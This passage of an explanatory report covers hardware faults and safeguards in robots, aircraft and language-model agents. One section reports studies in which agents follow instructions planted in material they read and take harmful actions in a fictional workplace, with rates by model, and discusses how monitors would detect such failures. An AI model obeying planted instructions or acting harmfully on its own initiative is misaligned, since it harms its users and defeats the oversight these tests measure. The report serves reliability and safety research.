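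| Duplicated execution | At least twice the computing | Errors in one of the two copies | A wrong weight that both copies read |
| Limits on activation values | 0.08% of chip area and 0.10% of power in CREATE's design | Very large errors | Wrong values within the normal range |
| Matrix checksums | About 1.6% more multiplications for 128 × 128 matrices | Errors in the multiplication | Errors smaller than the allowance for rounding |

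Detection and recovery also have to happen in time. Xie and colleagues note that recovering from a checksum error often means repeating the calculation, which may take too long for a machine that must act at once. Periodically comparing the stored weights with a saved checksum may also be too slow. In the OpenPilot runs, a check every ten seconds would often have come after the crash.

### CREATE's three layers of protection for robots

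A chip's power use falls roughly with the square of its voltage, so a robot can save a lot of battery power by running its computer at low voltage. But low voltage also causes more errors in the computer's calculations. CREATE aims to tolerate those errors instead of preventing them all.

The main test used JARVIS-1, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. A language model plans subtasks, such as mining logs, and a smaller controller network chooses each movement. The planner's success rate collapsed when about 2 bits in 100 million were wrong. The controller kept working until about 1 bit in 10,000 was wrong, a rate 5,000 times higher. One reason is that the controller makes a new decision at every step and can correct its last mistake, whereas one bad plan can misdirect hundreds of steps.

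The method adds protection at three levels:

1. In the circuit, the chip replaces out-of-range results with zero, as described above.
2. In the planner, engineers rearrange the weights in advance so that unusually large values spread across many numbers. For example, the values 10, 0, 0, 0 become 5, 5, 5, 5. The network's final output stays the same, but the normal range is narrower, so the circuit can use a tighter limit and catch smaller errors.
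3. In the controller, a small extra network predicts how strongly the controller will prefer one action over the rest. If it has a clear preference, as when chopping a tree, the chip raises the voltage to prevent errors. If many actions seem about equally good, as when wandering in search of a tree, the chip lowers it.

In simulations, this cut the energy used for computing by 40.6% on average without making the agent worse at its tasks. Xie and colleagues estimate that a robot's battery would last about 15% to 30% longer.

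The CREATE evaluation assumed that memory always delivered correct data, so its results do not show how well CREATE would handle flipped weights like those in the OpenPilot experiment. The third layer, which lowers the voltage when a robot has no clear preference between actions, could also be risky outside a game. A robot may have no clear preference because nothing important is happening, or because it faces an unfamiliar danger and cannot tell what to do. A robot working near people would need a separate measure of how much harm a wrong action could do.

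### The Airbus A320 event of October 2025

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched nose-down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. According to the accident record on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US investigation files, the aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent after four or five seconds, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The suspected source was an elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which controls surfaces on the tail and wings and runs conventional flight-control software, not AI.

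On November 28, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Airbus's recall could affect about 6,000 jets, Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*. Before each aircraft's next passenger flight, airlines had to replace either a recent software version, L104, or the computer that carried it. Most returned to the previous version, L103+, and by December 1 fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

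The evidence that radiation was the cause is indirect. SIDC reports that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator containing real aircraft computers and ruled out all of them except a bit flip from radiation. That conclusion depends on the list of causes being complete. A bit flip leaves no lasting damage, so examining the computer afterward may not show whether one occurred.

The Sun is unlikely to have caused the fault. In *Expert comment*, a statement from the Surrey Space Centre, Ryden and Dyer (2025) call Airbus's description of the radiation as "intense" puzzling, because radiation on October 30 was normal for the aircraft's altitude. The large solar storm came 12 days later. SIDC considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely, since these arrive all the time and a single particle can flip a bit.

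Investigators have been more cautious than Airbus. In *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the French agency BEA writes that the event "likely" occurred during a switchover between ELACs, and it does not mention radiation. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, lawyers for three passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's maker, Thales, have drawn attention to this. But a switchover would not rule out a bit flip, because it may explain when the nose dropped but not what went wrong in the computer.

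The latest order from the European regulator EASA, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 8, 2026), describes an ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. US investigators have not published a final cause, so radiation remains a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

The symptom alone cannot identify the cause. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 also pitched down suddenly, injuring more than 100 people, but Australian investigators judged a bit flip extremely unlikely. They blamed false angle-of-attack readings from one data unit and a flaw in how the flight computers handled them.

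Even if a particle flipped a bit on the JetBlue flight, the software determined whether the aircraft would pitch down. L103+ runs on the same type of computer, and regulators allow it to fly. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that no other computer cross-checked, and that it did not keep three copies of critical data. He acknowledges that this is a guess, since Airbus has not published the details. The A380 landing-gear software kept three copies, one with its bits inverted, so that it could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another. EASA still bans L104 but now accepts newer approved versions as well as L103+.

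## Computer faults in language-model agents

In a language-model agent, the model issues tool calls, such as a command to send an email or pay a bill, and other software carries them out. The model then reads the result and chooses the next action, so a fault in its weights can affect a series of actions. Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice for $1,450, and a bit flip in the weights leads the model to enter $14,500. The bank makes the payment and returns a confirmation. The model checks the confirmation with the same damaged weights, so it may accept the wrong amount.

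Working in steps also gives the model chances to correct itself, for example when a tool rejects a call and returns an error message. In a hypothetical case, a model that makes a wrong call in 5% of steps has a 64% chance of making at least one in a 20-step task. If it corrects a quarter of its wrong calls, the chance that at least one remains uncorrected is still 53%.

### Random faults in three models

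Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, recorded 6,814 complete runs of 218 tasks. More than 2,400 runs used an undamaged model. In each of the more than 4,300 others, the team picked one weight at random, flipped two of its bits and left the damage in place for the whole run. The tools and other software worked normally. These random flips are a better guide to accidental faults than the OpenPilot experiment, which searched for the most harmful bits, but they don't show how often such faults occur.

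The tasks came from three benchmarks:

- HomeBench asks the model to turn a request into commands for smart-home devices.
- AgentDojo gives the agent tools and a task that takes several turns. It also plants hostile instructions in the material the agent reads, to see whether the agent follows them.
- Agentic Misalignment puts the model in a fictional workplace where it could take a harmful action on its own initiative.

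The tests covered three open models with 27 to 30 billion weights: Qwen3.6, Qwen3.8 and Granite 4.1. On HomeBench, faults reduced Qwen3.6's accuracy from 75.6% to 71.4%. On AgentDojo, the share of tasks completed fell from 56.0% to 52.3% for Qwen3.6 and from 32.0% to 28.4% for Granite, but rose from 51.0% to 57.0% for Qwen3.8. Random damage is unlikely to improve a model by six points, so much of that rise is probably chance. The small drops in the other two models could also be partly chance.

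### Which errors the agents recovered from

Only AgentDojo gives an agent several turns, so the team could measure recovery only there. They looked at two kinds of error: malformed tool calls, in which the model gets the format or the arguments of a command wrong, and "token storms", in which it repeats one token (a word or part of a word) until it reaches its output limit.

| Model | Token storms | Recovered | Malformed tool calls | Recovered |
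|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 11.3% | 0% | 11.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8 | 1.3% | 0% | 61.4% | 25.9% |
| Granite 4.1 | 4.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

Agents recovered from malformed calls in two ways. Some found that the intended change had not happened and issued a corrected call. Others compared the failed call with the tool's specification and fixed the mismatch.

No agent recovered from a token storm, partly because the AgentDojo test ends a run when a turn contains no valid action. A program that cut off the repetition and asked the agent again might sometimes succeed, even though the damaged weight would still be there.

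The figures for malformed calls are harder to interpret because Rubey and colleagues describe them in one place as a share of faulted runs and in another as a share of tool calls. For Qwen3.8, the first reading doesn't fit the other results. If 61.4% of runs had contained a malformed call and only 25.9% of those had succeeded, at most 54.5% of all runs could have succeeded, but 57.0% did. The paper also doesn't give these figures for undamaged models.

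Faults made the agents generate more tokens. On HomeBench, the average output rose from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens, or 51%. Across all three benchmarks the increase was 38%, and runs with token storms accounted for 96% of the extra tokens. The median output rose by only 4% to 17%, depending on the benchmark.

Some faults produced fluent text and valid commands that were still wrong. The paper's examples include a misread number, an unjustified change to a transaction and a report sent to the wrong place. The paper doesn't count these errors. They are probably the most dangerous for an agent that handles money, because no format check would catch them.

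### Harmful actions and planted instructions

The behavioral results differ by model:

| Model | Harmful actions: undamaged | Harmful actions: faulted | Planted instructions followed: undamaged | Planted instructions followed: faulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 33.3% | 42.2% | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.8 | 5.6% | 3.4% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Granite 4.1 | 5.6% | 4.5% | 51.3% | 49.7% |

The rise in harmful actions by Qwen3.6 may be due to chance. The paper gives no run counts or error bars for this comparison, but its percentages would fit about 54 undamaged and 90 faulted runs per model. With those counts, the rise of 9 percentage points would be only slightly larger than its standard error of about 8. A separate classifier also labeled Qwen3.6's behavior harmful more often with faults, but probably on the same runs, so this adds little independent evidence. Rubey and colleagues call for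 more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from normal variation between runs.

For planted instructions, the team compared pairs of runs, one with the fault and one without, and included only pairs in which the agent read the instruction and completed the user's task both times. This excluded agents that resisted an attack only because they had stopped working. On average, faults made almost no difference.

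The team then ran Qwen3.6 on every AgentDojo task with one fault that had already led it to follow a planted instruction. The share of successful attacks rose from 31% to 43%, while task completion went from 56% to 58%. In tasks set in Slack, a workplace chat program, the share of successful attacks rose from 57% to 92%.

Because the team chose this fault for its bad effect, the result can't be used to estimate how common such faults are. But the choice does not explain the rise, because the replay covered all the tasks, not just the one where the fault had first caused trouble. The average could also look flat even if a few faults were dangerous. If one fault in 50 raised the attack rate by 12 points and the rest had no effect, the average would rise by only 0.24 points, too little for this experiment to detect.

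### What each monitor would have seen

An output monitor could easily catch a token storm by checking for repetition, and a malformed call by checking it against the tool's specification. It would miss a valid payment for the wrong amount unless it could get the right amount from another source. If the agent followed a planted instruction, the monitor might block the forbidden action, but its alarm would not indicate a hardware fault, because the undamaged model also followed such instructions in 31% of cases. The operator might then rewrite the agent's instructions and leave the damaged weight in use.

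A hardware monitor could instead use memory error reports or checksums of the weights. Both flipped bits were in the same weight, so they would normally share a memory word, and error-correcting memory would report them. The report would come before the agent did anything wrong, but also in the many runs where the fault did no visible harm. The memory would report nothing if the weight changed somewhere without this protection, such as in a processor that was copying it. Checking the weights against a saved checksum would reveal the change in either case, but not whether it had affected any decision.

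### Finding the damaged part of a model

Once operators suspect damage, they need to find it. Language models pass text through a stack of blocks, each of which adds to a running result. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) uses this structure to locate a flipped bit in two situations.

If a clean copy of the model exists, the software gives the same text to both the clean and the suspect copy and compares their internal states after each block. The first clear difference marks the damaged block. The software then narrows the search to one part of that block, compares checksums of the weight tables there, and checks individual weights only in a table that differs. For a model with 16 blocks, this takes about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion.

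When no clean copy is available, the software strengthens or weakens each block's contribution in turn and measures the model's error on test questions. Strengthening the damaged block makes the error rise sharply, and weakening it makes the error fall. This method identified the right block at all four positions tested in each of two Llama models.

The team could then switch off the damaged block. In the smaller model, one bit flip had cut accuracy on a multiple-choice exam from 61% to 3.2%, and switching off the block raised it to 51%. Copying the original weights from a clean model restored the full score.

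Karamat and colleagues used an attack method to choose bits that would do great damage. The model's score of 3.2% is far below what guessing would achieve, so it had probably stopped giving valid answers, and any output monitor would have raised an alarm. The fault that made Qwen3.6 more vulnerable to planted instructions did not reduce its task performance. A search based on exam errors might miss such a fault, but a comparison with a clean copy should find it.

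### Training damage behind a normal loss curve

Hardware faults can also corrupt a model during training. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and each adjustment builds on the last. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) was the first study of this problem on real faulty machines, which a cloud provider had removed from production.

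*LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports 7,664 complete training runs with simulated defects in a graphics processor (GPU). The researchers first simulated faults in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 chip, recorded how they corrupted results, and then reproduced those patterns during training. They found four kinds of harm:

1. The loss jumps and then returns to normal.
2. The loss jumps repeatedly and training gets steadily worse.
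3. The loss ends up too high, but without any jump or error message.
4. The loss looks normal throughout while the weights drift away from those of a fault-free run.

Most runs came through well. In 57% to 76% of them, depending on the model and number format, the final perplexity (a score based on the loss, where lower is better) stayed within 1% of normal. The number format strongly affected whether the remaining faults were visible. These are the results for the smaller of the two models:

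| Number format | Normal result | Worse model, no crash | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16 bits, wider range) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

FP8 looks the least reliable, but almost all of its harmful faults stopped the training, so engineers would have known about them. With FP16, more runs finished but produced a worse model.

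Tiny rounding differences can lead two healthy runs to different weights, so drifting weights do not prove damage. Language tests give better evidence. Models whose loss had looked normal scored below fault-free ones on a reading test and a test of what pronouns refer to. However, these tests covered only the larger of the two models, and only in BF16. Both models were versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million weights, so the results may not carry over to models hundreds of times larger.

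Engineers commonly check the loss for invalid numbers, such as infinity, and skip the training step if they find one. In *LLM-PRISM*, this check prevented many crashes. It could not detect corruption that left every number valid, and some FP16 runs still ended with much worse perplexity.

### Better signals during training

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a check that monitors the size of each weight adjustment instead of the loss. If the size jumps, the software repeats the step. In tests on a single GPU, injected faults raised the final loss of a 60-million-weight model from 3.50 to 3.61, and repeating suspicious steps brought it back to 3.50. The check added about 1% to the training time.

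*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared faults in different parts of a model. Errors in the query and key calculations, which determine how much weight a model gives to each earlier word, barely changed the loss at first but had the largest lasting effect. Errors in most other parts caused bigger jumps in the loss that faded.

The paper's own method, also called TrainSDC, performs the query and key calculations twice and compares the results. For other parts, it checks whether one machine's numbers are unusually large compared with the other machines'. It also protects gradients, the numbers that determine each weight adjustment, by multiplying them by 32,768 and dividing them by the same number before use. The multiplication sets more of their exponent bits to 1, so a bit flip tends to shrink a gradient rather than enlarge it, and shrinking does less harm.

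The team tested several methods on a Llama model with about a billion weights and injected 813 faults over 814 training steps. Small faults corrupted 10 values each, and large faults corrupted 100,000 each.

| Method | Rise in perplexity, small faults | Rise in perplexity, large faults | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4.04 | Training broke down | None |
| Watch for jumps in the loss | 4.03 | 27.6 | About 0% |
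| Check for invalid numbers | 4.04 | 28.6 | About 0% |
| Watch the size of weight adjustments | 2.49 | 1.25 | 12.1% |
| TrainSDC | About 0 | 0.17 | 1.65% |

The two methods with the lowest overhead did not help against small faults. TrainSDC did best, though mostly through prevention: multiplying the gradients alone limited the rise from small faults to 0.07. In a separate test, its check for unusually large numbers caught only 17 of 48 small faults. The 12.1% overhead of monitoring weight adjustments is far above the 1% that Altenbernd and colleagues measured on their own system, so overhead depends heavily on the setup.

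Xia and colleagues designed TrainSDC for transient faults. A GPU with a lasting defect could make the same mistake in both calculations, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

### Faulty processors in production

Two studies from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, examine real hardware defects. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called AEGIS. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. AEGIS compares fingerprints of the original and recalculated results, which should match exactly. It also checks matrix multiplications with checksums and repeats suspicious calculations when the GPUs would otherwise be idle.

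AEGIS detected 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, and it slowed training by 0.86%. At that rate, it would detect about one incident every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure. Other checks later found one more faulty GPU, with an error in a part of the calculation that AEGIS did not cover.

The faults persisted but caused errors only intermittently. One GPU gave a wrong result about twice in a billion repetitions of the same calculation, so repeating a calculation would usually expose an error, but the GPU would pass almost any short test. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, found faults in only two of eight machines known to be faulty. In one of the eight, a single bit had flipped in memory without triggering the error correction that should have repaired it.

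Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs and found that their memory error counts, clock speeds and temperatures all looked healthy. About 40% of the defects appeared roughly a year after the GPUs entered service, so testing new hardware would have missed them. The team's diagnostic system, SDCHunter, has two halves of a cluster repeat the same training steps on the same data and looks for any difference. The paper compares how many confirmed defective GPUs each approach found:

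| Approach | Share found |
|---|---|
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| Watching the loss and the size of gradients | 25% |
| Repeating the work and comparing results | 100% |

The 100% figure overstates how well the method works, because a faulty GPU that never made an error during a repeat might not have been among the confirmed cases. SDCHunter found 91% of artificial faults. It starts only after engineers notice something suspicious, whereas AEGIS runs all the time.

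In these cases, monitoring only the model's loss or only the chip's health readings would have missed most of the defects. Comparing the results of calculations worked better, but a mismatch does not prove that the hardware is faulty. Lei and colleagues traced one AEGIS alarm to a bug in the training software.

If nobody catches the corruption during training, it becomes much harder to trace. An agent may later run the damaged model on a healthy computer, where the memory would report no errors and the weights would match their saved checksum, because the checksum came from the damaged version. A monitor of outputs could still flag a harmful action, but nothing would link it to a GPU that had failed months earlier. How often this happens is unknown. The injection experiments in *LLM-PRISM* and those by Xia and colleagues and by Altenbernd and colleagues measured how well models predict text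 or answer language questions. They did not test whether training faults make agents more likely to take harmful actions.

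## Choosing a response and keeping the backup free of the fault

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the system needs a safer action and working parts to carry it out. In May 2016, for example, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 fighter during a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) software then took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

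Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this rescue to introduce runtime assurance, a design that typically has four parts:

- The main controller does the normal flying or driving. It can be a person, or software too complex to verify fully.
- The monitor checks the machine's state and the main controller's commands.
- The backup controller is simpler, so engineers can verify it more thoroughly.
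- The switch determines which controller's commands reach the machine.

The version that switches between two complete controllers is called the Simplex architecture. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

Engineers can update the main controller without verifying the safety parts again. An aviation standard from ASTM (2021) lets the main function use components, such as car parts, that don't meet aviation development rules. The protective parts must still meet the assurance level that a safety assessment sets. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

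### Switching while the backup can still succeed

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no rule yet from safe states, in which the backup controller can keep the system from ever breaking one. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no backup controller can keep it from crashing. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the car is still in a safe state.

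If a car can brake at b and the wall is a distance d away, its highest safe speed is:

v = √(2bd)

In practice the monitor checks only at intervals and the brakes take time to respond. These are the highest safe speeds 50 meters from the wall, with an invented delay of 0.3 seconds during which the car keeps its speed:

| | Braking at 6 m/s² | Braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 24.5 m/s | 20.0 m/s |
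| Delay of 0.3 seconds | 22.8 m/s | 18.8 m/s |

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to allow for the delay. Engineers shrink the set of safe states by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the time between checks.

The right-hand column shows the effect of the same brake wear as in the following-distance example. At 22 m/s, a monitor that still used the old braking figure would leave the main controller in charge, because its limit is 22.8 m/s. If the backup then braked as hard as it could, the car would still hit the wall at about 12 m/s, even though the backup's software had worked perfectly.

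Engineers can calculate the safe states in advance, which makes each check quick. But this is very difficult for complex machines, and the result often excludes many states that are safe. The software can instead simulate the backup's maneuver from the current state at every check. Hobbs and colleagues note that this works better when the machine changes, because the simulation needs only new figures. For example, a health monitor could supply the current braking ability. The simulation must end in a state the machine can stay in, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an airplane, and it becomes less accurate the longer the maneuver lasts.

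The switch also needs a rule for returning control. Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed. Other systems keep the backup in charge until a specified condition is met, which is often better after a hardware fault. For example, if the brakes are weakened but the main controller still operates as if they were good, returning control after each rescue would lead to another emergency.

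### Degraded modes and minimal-risk stops

Stopping is the usual last resort for cars. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on highways, requires a "minimum risk maneuver" if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. The maneuver starts at least 10 seconds after the request. The car normally turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop in its lane, braking at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it may start the maneuver at once and brake harder. California requires driverless cars to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", which may mean a complete stop, when the driving system fails.

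A car traveling at 20 m/s needs 50 meters to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². The worn brakes in the example can't slow the car any faster than this, so they would have no reserve for an emergency. Stopping in a live lane also exposes the car to traffic from behind, so driving to the shoulder may be safer if the steering and cameras still work.

Stopping is dangerous for many machines. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, gives the examples of a robot that is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. Such a robot may need to put down its load or reach stable support before stopping. If some abilities remain safe, it can continue in a degraded mode, for example at lower speed, in a smaller area or without the skills that depend on a broken sensor. The survey also recommends that, before starting a task, a robot reserve enough power for a safe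 recovery. The wildfire drone would need enough fuel to fly its planned route and still reach an emergency landing site.

Damage can also make the backup's usual maneuver impossible. An essay in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2011) explains that damage can shrink an aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds and maneuvers it can safely fly, and that the controller has to detect the new limits. *Safe decision making for risk mitigation of UAS* (Castano and Xu, 2019) presents a design in which a faulty drone looks for a nearby emergency landing site or, if that fails, crashes at a point far from populated areas.

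### When every option breaks a rule

Engineers often divide a machine's goals into hard limits, which it must never break, and soft preferences. In Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, the computer scientist Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn points out that this division gives no guidance when the machine has to act but every option breaks a hard limit.

Suppose a drone with a failing motor can either land immediately in a closed zone or fly on to a legal site. In this invented example, the probability of injuring someone is 0.001 if it lands immediately and 0.02 if it flies on, because the motor may fail on the way. Under a strict priority order that puts life first, the drone lands in the closed zone because the risk of injury is lower. The law would affect the choice only if the risks were equal.

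A weighted sum adds the two concerns together. If λ is the penalty for landing illegally, the scores are:

| | Closed zone | Legal site |
|---|---|---|
| Injury risk | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Legal penalty | λ | 0 |
| Total (lower is better) | 0.001 + λ | 0.02 |

The drone chooses the legal site when 0.001 + λ > 0.02, that is, when λ > 0.019. Designers who set λ at 0.019 treat one illegal landing as being as bad as a 1.9% chance of injuring someone. Few people would accept this for an empty closed zone, but many might for a military firing range, where a landing could cause other harm.

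Wongpiromsarn objects that weighted sums hide such choices inside a single number and let a system trade safety for efficiency. Engineers can partly address the first problem by working out the exchange rate, as above. This becomes harder when a system adds up dozens of goals, and several minor ones together may outweigh a risk to life.

Strict ordering has the opposite weakness. If the legal site had an injury risk of 0.00101 instead of 0.02, a system using life-first ordering would still choose the closed zone. It would break the law to avoid one injury in 100,000 landings, a difference much smaller than the likely error in either estimate.

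An obvious repair is to treat two risks as equal if they differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.001, and let the law decide between them. But this can produce a circle. Consider three routes:

| Route | Injury risk | Time in the closed zone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0010 | 60 seconds |
| B | 0.0018 | 30 seconds |
| C | 0.0026 | 0 seconds |

B beats A, because their risks count as equal and B spends less time in the zone. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because its risk is lower by 0.0016, which is above the threshold. A planner that compared the routes in pairs could choose any of them, depending on the order of comparison.

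The drone could avoid the circle by counting only the part of the injury risk above a fixed acceptable level, such as 0.005. All three routes would then score zero on injury, and the drone would choose C on legal grounds. In the original choice, the closed zone would score zero and the legal site 0.015, so the drone would still land in the closed zone. If two options were both above the limit, a small difference in risk would still decide between them, and somebody has to justify the value of 0.005.

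Wongpiromsarn and two colleagues developed a more general method called rulebooks. Each rule measures how badly an action violates it, and some rules rank above others. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) defines one action as at least as good as another if every rule it violates more is outranked by a rule it violates less. This definition rules out circles because each route has a fixed score on each rule, whereas the threshold that caused a circle above depended on which two routes were being compared.

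A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked. For example, a law could put avoiding harm first and let manufacturers decide whether staying in the lane matters more than staying away from the curb. But if the rulebook doesn't rank protecting life against obeying the law, neither of the drone's landing sites ranks above the other. The method would return both as acceptable, and the system would need another way to choose between them.

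### An aircraft whose brakes fail on the runway

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues present a program that ranks ethical concerns when a pilotless aircraft runs out of normal plans. The program treats those plans as acceptable and requests new ones from an outside planner only when none is available or the current one is not working. A detected hardware fault can therefore trigger the ethical reasoning.

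In one scenario, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for takeoff. The program has three routes, and a higher number marks a more serious concern:

| Route | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft (1), runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Own aircraft (1), a member of the airport staff (3) |
| Go straight on | A crewed aircraft crossing ahead (4) |

The aircraft turns left because the program compares the routes by the most serious concern on each. In a second scenario, involving another aircraft in flight, avoiding a collision ranks above following the legal rules of the air.

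The paper's printed code for the runway scenario numbers the concerns in reverse, with 4 for the aircraft itself and 1 for the crewed aircraft. With those numbers, the aircraft would go straight on under the paper's own rule for comparing plans. This is probably a slip in the listing, since the program reportedly turns left, but it shows that an error in this small table can change which plan is chosen.

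A larger limitation is that the program considers only whether a route puts a concern at risk, not how great the risk is. In the failing-motor example, both landings put people at risk, so they would tie on the most serious concern. Landing in the closed zone also breaks the law, so the program would choose the legal site, where the chance of injury is 20 times higher. A life-first order can therefore lead to either site, depending on whether it accounts for probabilities.

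The method's main strength is that engineers can check it exhaustively. Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, describes three ways in which the team explored the possible cases:

1. They tried every combination of violated concerns and checked that the aircraft always chose the least unethical plan.
2. They varied which plans were available and checked that it landed on a road only if no field was available.
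3. They varied which plans succeeded and checked that it always moved on to the least unethical plan.

The later journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), says the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If a faulty sensor wrongly reports that the brakes work, the aircraft may run into the crewed plane even though the proof still holds.

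Checking the choice also does not show that the ranking is right. Dennis gives the example of a smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire. Keeping people safe scored +10 and making them leave the house scored −1, so evacuation was clearly worthwhile. But the home followed a principle that forbids intending anything bad, even as a means to something good, and making people leave was the means of keeping them safe. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue more generally that collecting people's values does not guarantee that such a system is correct.

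### NASA's Moral Compass

NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) extended the ideas behind Auto GCAS to aircraft with several monitors that may call for different maneuvers. One monitor tracks the ground, another tracks other aircraft, and others cover matters such as airspace boundaries. In Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), Mark Skoog, the project's lead researcher, says the team kept the monitors separate because a single monitor for every hazard would become as hard to certify as the AI it was supposed to supervise.

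Each monitor estimates the consequence of not getting control, and a component called the Moral Compass gives control to the monitor with the highest estimate. The estimates come from separate "rules of behavior", which a regulator could supply. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, the software ranks human safety first, then property, then the mission, so it may let a drone be destroyed to protect a piloted aircraft.

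Acting only on the highest reported consequence is simple and predictable, but it can ignore the combined weight of several smaller ones. Suppose the ground monitor reports 6 and calls for a left turn, while the air traffic and boundary monitors report 5 and 4 and call for a right turn. The system turns left. A strict order is meant to produce this result if 6 represents a death and the other two represent property damage, but the result is questionable if all three figures represent similar risks to people.

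Skoog, in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, reports drone flights from May 2017 that included conflicts between monitors for a no-fly zone, a 600-foot obstacle and the ground. His plan for the next version of EVAA adds monitors for privacy and for the health of the aircraft's own systems, so EVAA could weigh a hardware problem against an ethical rule in one place. According to *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), the pandemic interrupted flight tests of this later version, so the evidence for it comes mainly from simulators.

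### Monitors that fail together

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous events. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of these events. If a shared sensor causes all their misses, both miss the same 10%, so the second monitor catches no events that the first one misses.

Most real pairs fall somewhere between. Suppose a shared GPS receiver hides 2% of events from both monitors, and the rest of their misses are independent. Each must then miss about 8.2% of the remaining events to reach its total of 10%. The chance that both miss an event is:

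0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082² = about 2.7%

A third monitor with the same receiver would reduce this only to about 2.05%, and adding more such monitors could never bring it below 2%. Replacing the shared receiver in one of the original two would help more than adding a third monitor.

Extra monitors also raise more false alarms. If two monitors raise independent false alarms in 1% and 2% of flight hours, the chance of at least one in an hour is:

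1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 2.98%

Over a 10-hour flight this comes to about 26%. Requiring both monitors to agree would nearly eliminate false alarms but would miss many more real events:

| Rule for acting | Dangerous events missed | Hours with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Either monitor can trigger the backup | 1% | 2.98% |
| Both monitors must agree | 19% | 0.02% |

These figures are correct only if the two monitors' errors are independent. If the monitors share a sensor, the first rule can look better in ordinary use because false alarms that coincide count only once. The combined false alarm rate could fall from 2.98% to 2% while the share of missed events rose from 1% to 10%. An operator who judged the monitors by their false alarms would then prefer the pair that misses more events.

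The same arithmetic applies to the controllers. Hobbs and colleagues report that commercial aviation requires strict proof of safety for any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. Suppose a main controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and its backup fails to correct one such error in 100,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous error goes uncorrected once in a billion hours. But if both controllers run on a power supply that fails once in 10 million hours, the rate is about 100 times higher.

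*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. If the main controller, monitor and backup run on one computer, a crashed operating system or a damaged processor could disable all three.

### Separate sensors, processors and chips

A second sensor helps most when it works differently from the first. A second GPS receiver protects against a broken receiver but not against jamming, while a camera that recognizes landmarks can help in both cases. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists less obvious connections between sensors, including shared clocks, power supplies, calibration procedures and training data. For example, two different sensors calibrated with the same faulty instrument may give the same wrong answer.

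When sensors disagree, the survey recommends cautious fusion or a degraded mode instead of automatically averaging their readings. On the Lion Air flight, averaging the two angle-of-attack readings would only have halved the 21° error.

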